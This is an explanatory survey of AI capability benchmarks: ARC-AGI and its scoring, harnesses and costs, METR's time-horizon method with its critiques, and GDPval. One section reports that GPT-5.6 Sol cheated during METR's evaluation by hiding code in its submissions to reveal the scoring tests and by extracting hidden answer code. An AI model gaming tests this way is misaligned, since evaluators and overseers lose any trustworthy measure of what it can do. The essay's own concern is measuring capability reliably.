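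He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × unfamiliarity of the task) / (prior knowledge + practice)

Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that could produce the relevant information. No general method can calculate these lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

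Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, and each practice game adds one unit of experience. The first program needs 10 games and the second needs 9,990, so the denominators, knowledge plus experience, are 20 and 10,000, and the first program is 500 times as intelligent on this task. But suppose the first program learned so quickly only because its developers had built in 9,990 units of knowledge about cards. Both denominators would then be 10,000, and the first program would have no advantage if the game was equally unfamiliar to both. Counting only practice games would still make it appear 999 times as efficient, because it needed 10 games instead of 9,990.

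The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An expert who has stopped learning still seems intelligent. The definition is easier to defend as an account of the quality that tests of accumulated skill don't measure.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps. In the second grids, every black cell enclosed by green cells has turned yellow, so the test-taker has to notice the difference between inside and outside.

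The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to others should help little. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles often require several steps of reasoning or applying rules in sequence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. The foundation tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

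Machines made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test. Language models that answer without first reasoning step by step still did poorly in March 2026.

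### Cost beside accuracy

Chollet's formula doesn't count money or computing, but a system can also raise its score during the test by spending more on computing to generate many candidate answers. ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task. The chart often connects a model's results at several levels of reasoning, forming partial curves of score against cost.

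In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two computing settings. At the lower setting, o3 solved 75.7 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $20 each. At the higher setting, it used 172 times as much computing and solved 87.5 percent. ARC Prize later estimated the cost of the higher setting at about $4,500 per puzzle. In 2026, it verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, less than one eight-thousandth of that estimate. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI series, also finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

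ARC Prize reported that at the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $2.20 per task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored about 16 points higher, at 54 percent, but cost $30 per task, nearly 14 times as much.

These prices cover only the test, and a developer may already have paid for the skill during training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which a developer has a model create and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the cycle, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The model then has little left to work out on the real test.

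The foundation believes that something like this happened with both early versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning log from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers. The prompt didn't explain the code or mention ARC-AGI, but the model correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much this knowledge raised its score. Some of the fall in price since o3 may therefore have come from shifting spending from the test to the training run.

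### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo command and the option to select a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. The first level of each game is a tutorial easy enough to win occasionally by luck, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned so far.

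One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to work out which shape they control, how to win, what happens when they meet a guard and where the patrols will go next. In one trial, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September 2026, write its own code for the game. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then others for combat and for the patrols.

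The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts with a median length of 7.4 minutes. Participants tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Because of this selection rule, the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

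For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they made and takes roughly the middle one as its baseline. If that person made *h* moves and the AI made *a*, the AI's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)², up to a limit of 115 percent.

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person to finish a level gets 25 percent for it, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves discourages trial and error, the approach that won a preview contest in 2025. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels contribute 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total, so an AI that finishes only the first three, using twice the human number of moves, scores 10 percent. To save money, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because finishing the level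 would then earn at most 4 percent for it.

ARC-AGI scoring uses the number of moves as a proxy for experience in Chollet's formula. It doesn't count the thinking behind each move, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can spend an hour and hundreds of dollars on one move without lowering its score.

The baseline also represents a better-than-average player, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but under the scoring rule you would expect an average well below 100 percent.

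### From 0.50 percent to 99.9 percent

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 percent at launch, when AI systems were compared with the second-best of ten human players. The foundation's paper, revised in April, uses a more lenient baseline and reports a top score of 0.50 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent.

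On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are from the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. No later model appears to have beaten the Standard score by early October.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model can write notes in its replies and see them on later turns, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI examined the official set-up in July and found that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most 42 frames, which a long game can easily exceed.

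The Provider Adapter uses two features of OpenAI's interface. One retains the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, condenses a long record so that the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI had already tried both on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

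| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

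The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. With reasoning set to none, Astra still gained more than 60 points from the adapter. If that setting turns reasoning off, there was little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain at that level must have come from better handling of the record. ARC Prize has not published separate results for the two features.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the comparable figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, without features its developer designed. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol had used the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's Standard score of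 62.7 percent.

Chollet does not consider the adapter's features cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out benchmark-specific harnesses but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and the cost. Tests at the time of the launch show why he excludes such harnesses. One that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

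The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and it averaged 51.7 percent fewer moves per level.

Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculates that electricity equal to the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. That comparison favors the human because the price of using Astra covers much more than electricity.

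### Why the scores rose so fast

Scores rose from 0.50 percent to 99.9 percent in less than six months, partly because the harness changed. Sol's result suggests that earlier models could also have scored higher with a better memory of the game. But Astra scored eight times as much as Sol under the Standard conditions, so the harness can't explain the whole rise.

The private games are the main evidence for a real gain in learning. The foundation deliberately made them harder than the public games and different from them, so copying a strategy from the public games should not get a system far. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Astra's notes suggest that it grasped the rules. In one game,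 where bars lengthen and shorten, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", identifying each bar by its colour number.

None of this prevents developers from training for the format. They can generate thousands of similar games without access to the private ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls this a form of overfitting that ARC Prize tries to discount on its official leaderboard. ARC Prize can refuse a specially built harness, but it cannot tell from a score what a company put into its training data. The most serious gap between the definition and the test is that such training would add to prior knowledge and lower the result in Chollet's formula, while the benchmark counts only the moves in the game. A heavily prepared system can therefore get the same score as a quick learner.

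The test is also much narrower than the foundation's definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules, a handful of controls and no language. Most people who solve one do so in minutes, whereas learning to nurse or run a business takes years. A system that retained nothing between games would lose no points. Before Astra's result, Aguilera Briones similarly warned that the series might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

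The games may not measure learning alone. People play them on a screen, while models receive each frame as text, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the results. The foundation replies that perception is not the limit, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game with the same text format. A result from one game shows that a model can handle the format, but it doesn't rule out that the format sometimes makes models use extra moves.

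ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at Astra's launch, suggesting that people might look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize designs each version of the benchmark around things that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a high score shows that developers have closed one such gap. Astra's first attempt at a new kind of task, before any developer had a chance to train for it, would be a better test of whether it learns efficiently.

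## METR's time horizon: capability in hours of human work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take most people minutes, while much paid work takes hours or days. METR's time horizon covers more of that range. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work alone.

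### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR has skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the agent the same task several times (about eight in the original study, six more recently) and marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how much the agent speeds up a program, a run succeeds when its score reaches METR's threshold for human performance.

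Agents mostly succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones, with a mixture in between. To locate the change, METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's results. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight hours to sixteen.

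Suppose the fit gives an agent a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. On a 240-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50 percent. On a task half as long, *p* is 65 percent, and on one twice as long, 35 percent. For the 80 percent horizon, β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80 percent horizon is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

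The 50 and 80 percent horizons come from the same curve, so the 80 percent horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note for METR on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors warns that an agent can get better at hard tasks and see its 80 percent horizon fall. Suppose the agent above starts solving some very long tasks, so that *h* doubles to 480 minutes but the curve flattens to a β of 0.4. Its 80 percent horizon then drops from 48 minutes to 43, even if it does no worse on short tasks.

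### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person no more than 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take a person between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to convert data to a new format after inferring the rules from examples. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours.

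METR's "baseliners", the people who do the tasks for comparison, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended universities ranked in the world's top 100. Kwa and colleagues' original study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the two collections with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts (51 percent) succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

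Both conventions probably make horizons shorter. According to the note for METR, baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if METR treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, its estimates of task length would rise. Using ordinary averages would also raise them, by about 25 percent. An agent that solved the same tasks would then get a longer horizon.

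The shortage of long tasks is more serious. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Once a model can solve most of the long tasks, few remain for finding the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

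### From three and a half minutes to at least 16 hours

The table shows how far the 50 percent horizon has risen since GPT-4. The first five estimates come from METR's January table.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
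| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

Opus 4.6's interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

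Part of the early rise came from better handling of mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that hadn't worked, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

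The doubling time depends on the starting year. The original paper put it at 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. With the new suite, METR got 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If a model has a one-hour horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 3.6 hours with a 196-day doubling time, 6.9 hours with 131 days and 17 hours with 89 days.

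The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. The new suite lowered the estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but found this explained a relatively small share of the changes.

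In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from following chance variation too closely. According to its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The January figures in the table predate the correction. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it makes little difference to a trend of six and a half doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

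Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found a linear rise over most of the range, but almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

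Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024. Lee puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may therefore come from the scale, but probably not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both lie above the stretch, and the horizon doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between them, or about once every 113 days. But that calculation uses only two models, both with wide confidence intervals. METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that the times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, so a systematic error in them could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

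### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The result depended mainly on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

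| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts ten tasks of 20 hours each, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, the horizons are 4, 12.5 and 53 hours, respectively. Because METR has so few long tasks, a few disputed runs can move the whole curve.

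METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in the test as equal to doing the work, and gives a figure far outside the range where METR trusts its task suite. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. It would also overstate Sol's ability if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

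Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. More fundamentally, METR was trying to measure a capability, and cheating is a tendency. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A better estimate would need tasks that Sol could not exploit, or instructions that reliably stopped it from cheating.

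METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Measurements since Sol

METR has since relied less on the old suite. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on five difficult tasks to judge how much it might speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of rated conceptual arguments. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

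On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

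In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tests take longer to score than coding tasks, and people may disagree about the scores, but the tests address the most common complaint about the original suite.

### Tidy tasks and real work

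Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too clean, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He draws on differences between the tasks and real work that METR had already listed. A program scores every task, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. An engineer's daily work often has none of these features.

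To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The test covered only tasks in METR's suite, and even the messiest of these had automatic scoring. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

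Automatic scoring may also help models because, as the note for METR points out, developers could train them on any automatically scored task. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its puzzles. To avoid overestimating real performance, test-makers therefore have to build more realistic problems than AI companies build for training, which is hard.

The best evidence from real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

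One can fit METR's curve to those figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The fit gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, 2.2 hours is far less than the 12 hours METR reported for a model released in February. The growth rate looks closer to METR's, with the horizon doubling in about five months.

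In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a much larger gap at the 80 percent level. The horizons he takes from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, and he argues that the gap is widening. But the benchmark horizons are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements. Horizons at the 80 percent level also depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

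### Whose hours

Some of the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's may come from how familiar the people used for comparison are with the work. METR's baseliners start each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its code. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

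If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes one of its researchers 2.2 hours would take a contractor 11 to 40 hours, which would put OpenAI's results in the same range as METR's. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks at another organisation, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, the length of a task depends on who does it, so "a 12-hour task" means little without that information.

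Witkin also objects that the baseliners are an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as contractors and skilled professionals, and concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about any single task, but when Kwa and colleagues added random errors to the human times, the trend changed little.

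A constant bias would also not change the doubling time. If an expert who knew the code needed only a fifth of each recorded time, a 12-hour horizon would become 2.4 hours, and every other horizon would shrink by the same factor. Models would reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later, which is about 15 months if horizons double every 196 days and about 7 months if they double every 89 days.

But the bias may not be constant. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of fixes to real software. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. They attribute the difference partly to time estimates that were too short for the easiest fixes, which made older models look worse than they were. Witkin's criticism therefore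 weakens estimates of particular horizons and claims of recent acceleration more than it weakens the finding that horizons grew from seconds to hours in about six years.

### The 50 percent bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises how carefully METR built its tasks but rejects both human time as a measure of difficulty and 50 percent as a standard of success. The data partly support using human time. Across the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83 percent of the variation in models' average success rates. But tasks of the same length still differed widely in difficulty, and on one set of freelance software jobs, price, a rough proxy for hours, did not predict success at all.

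On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those, but the time horizon alone doesn't identify them.

A 50 percent success rate is too low for much real work. According to the note for METR, some tasks need a success rate above 98 percent before automation is worthwhile, especially if mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect. METR replies that the trend is nearly the same at 80 percent. In the original study, the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days for the 50 percent horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

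That expectation is hard to test. In the example with a 240-minute horizon, the formula puts the 99 percent horizon at about 71 seconds, but this is an extrapolation to a part of the curve where METR has too little data. According to the note, measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in fewer than 1 percent of them. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

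### Differences between domains

METR has also applied the method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on these tasks. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

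METR says it never claimed a single horizon for all work. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This profile is jagged because the tasks AI does badly are no harder for people than the ones it does well. A horizon therefore always has to be reported for a particular domain, and averaging across domains would require someone to decide how much weight to give tasks such as making coffee.

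### Hours without a price

METR's time horizon chart also doesn't show how much each agent spent. Two agents could both have 12-hour horizons even if one costs $20 per attempt and the other $2,000. A skilled person charging $50 an hour would cost $600 for a 12-hour task. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens to do its best, so the horizon estimates what an agent can do when given ample tokens and time.

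The time horizon therefore belongs to neither family of definition. Like an economic measure, it counts completed work, but it measures that work in human working time and leaves out the price. It uses people as the standard, as the cognitive measures do, but doesn't separate memory from reasoning or show why an agent failed. METR has since proposed the expenditure horizon, which adds the price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement.

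## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: tests made of professional work

Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which make up only a small part of the work people do at computers. Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025 cover much more of it. In OpenAI's GDPval, the AI has to produce the kind of document an office worker hands to a client or manager, such as a price quote or an investigator's report. The Remote Labor Index, made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, mostly reuses projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. On both benchmarks, people compare the AI's work with a professional's. In February 2026, the best score was 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

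### How OpenAI chose the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. From each sector, the researchers chose the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify digital occupations, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its work.

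Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list and international health standards. The median task takes a professional four hours. A few very long tasks raise the average to between seven and nine hours, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The professionals estimated these times, and other experts checked them. Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying its hours by the median wage in the occupation.

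### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, for its launch results and published them. A grader from the occupation saw the request and two or more unlabeled finished products, then ranked the products. Each model did each task three times and three graders judged each result, so a model's score was based on 1,980 comparisons with a professional's work. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

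Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6 percent wins or ties. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They give the top score in February 2026 as 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 percent of comparisons and tied 14 percent. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort won 50 percent and tied 21 percent, so it was ten points behind on wins alone but only three points behind when ties were included. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark leaves out ties by default, but Brand and Burnham prefer to include them because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

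Human level on this scale means winning about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, rather than scoring 100 percent. If two equally good professionals did the same tasks, graders would prefer each one's work about that often. GPT-5.2 Pro won more than twice as often as it lost, so by this standard it had passed the experts.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 percent the new expert preferred the model's version. In the other 48 percent or so, they judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Experts often disagree about such work. In the main comparison they agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement.

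Results also depended on the type of file a model had to produce. GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude did better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and its win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI prompted it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting.

### The saving after review and rework

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much money the models could save. The simplest estimate divides the cost of the professional's work by the cost of the model's. If a task costs $400 by hand and a model does it for $2, the naive saving is 200-fold. But someone has to check the result, and a person has to redo the task when the result isn't good enough. The expected cost of trying the model once is then

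C₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of review, w is the chance that the model's work wins and H is the cost of doing the task by hand. Suppose review costs $100 and the model wins half the time. The total is 2 + 100 + 0.5 × 400, or $302, which is a saving of about a quarter.

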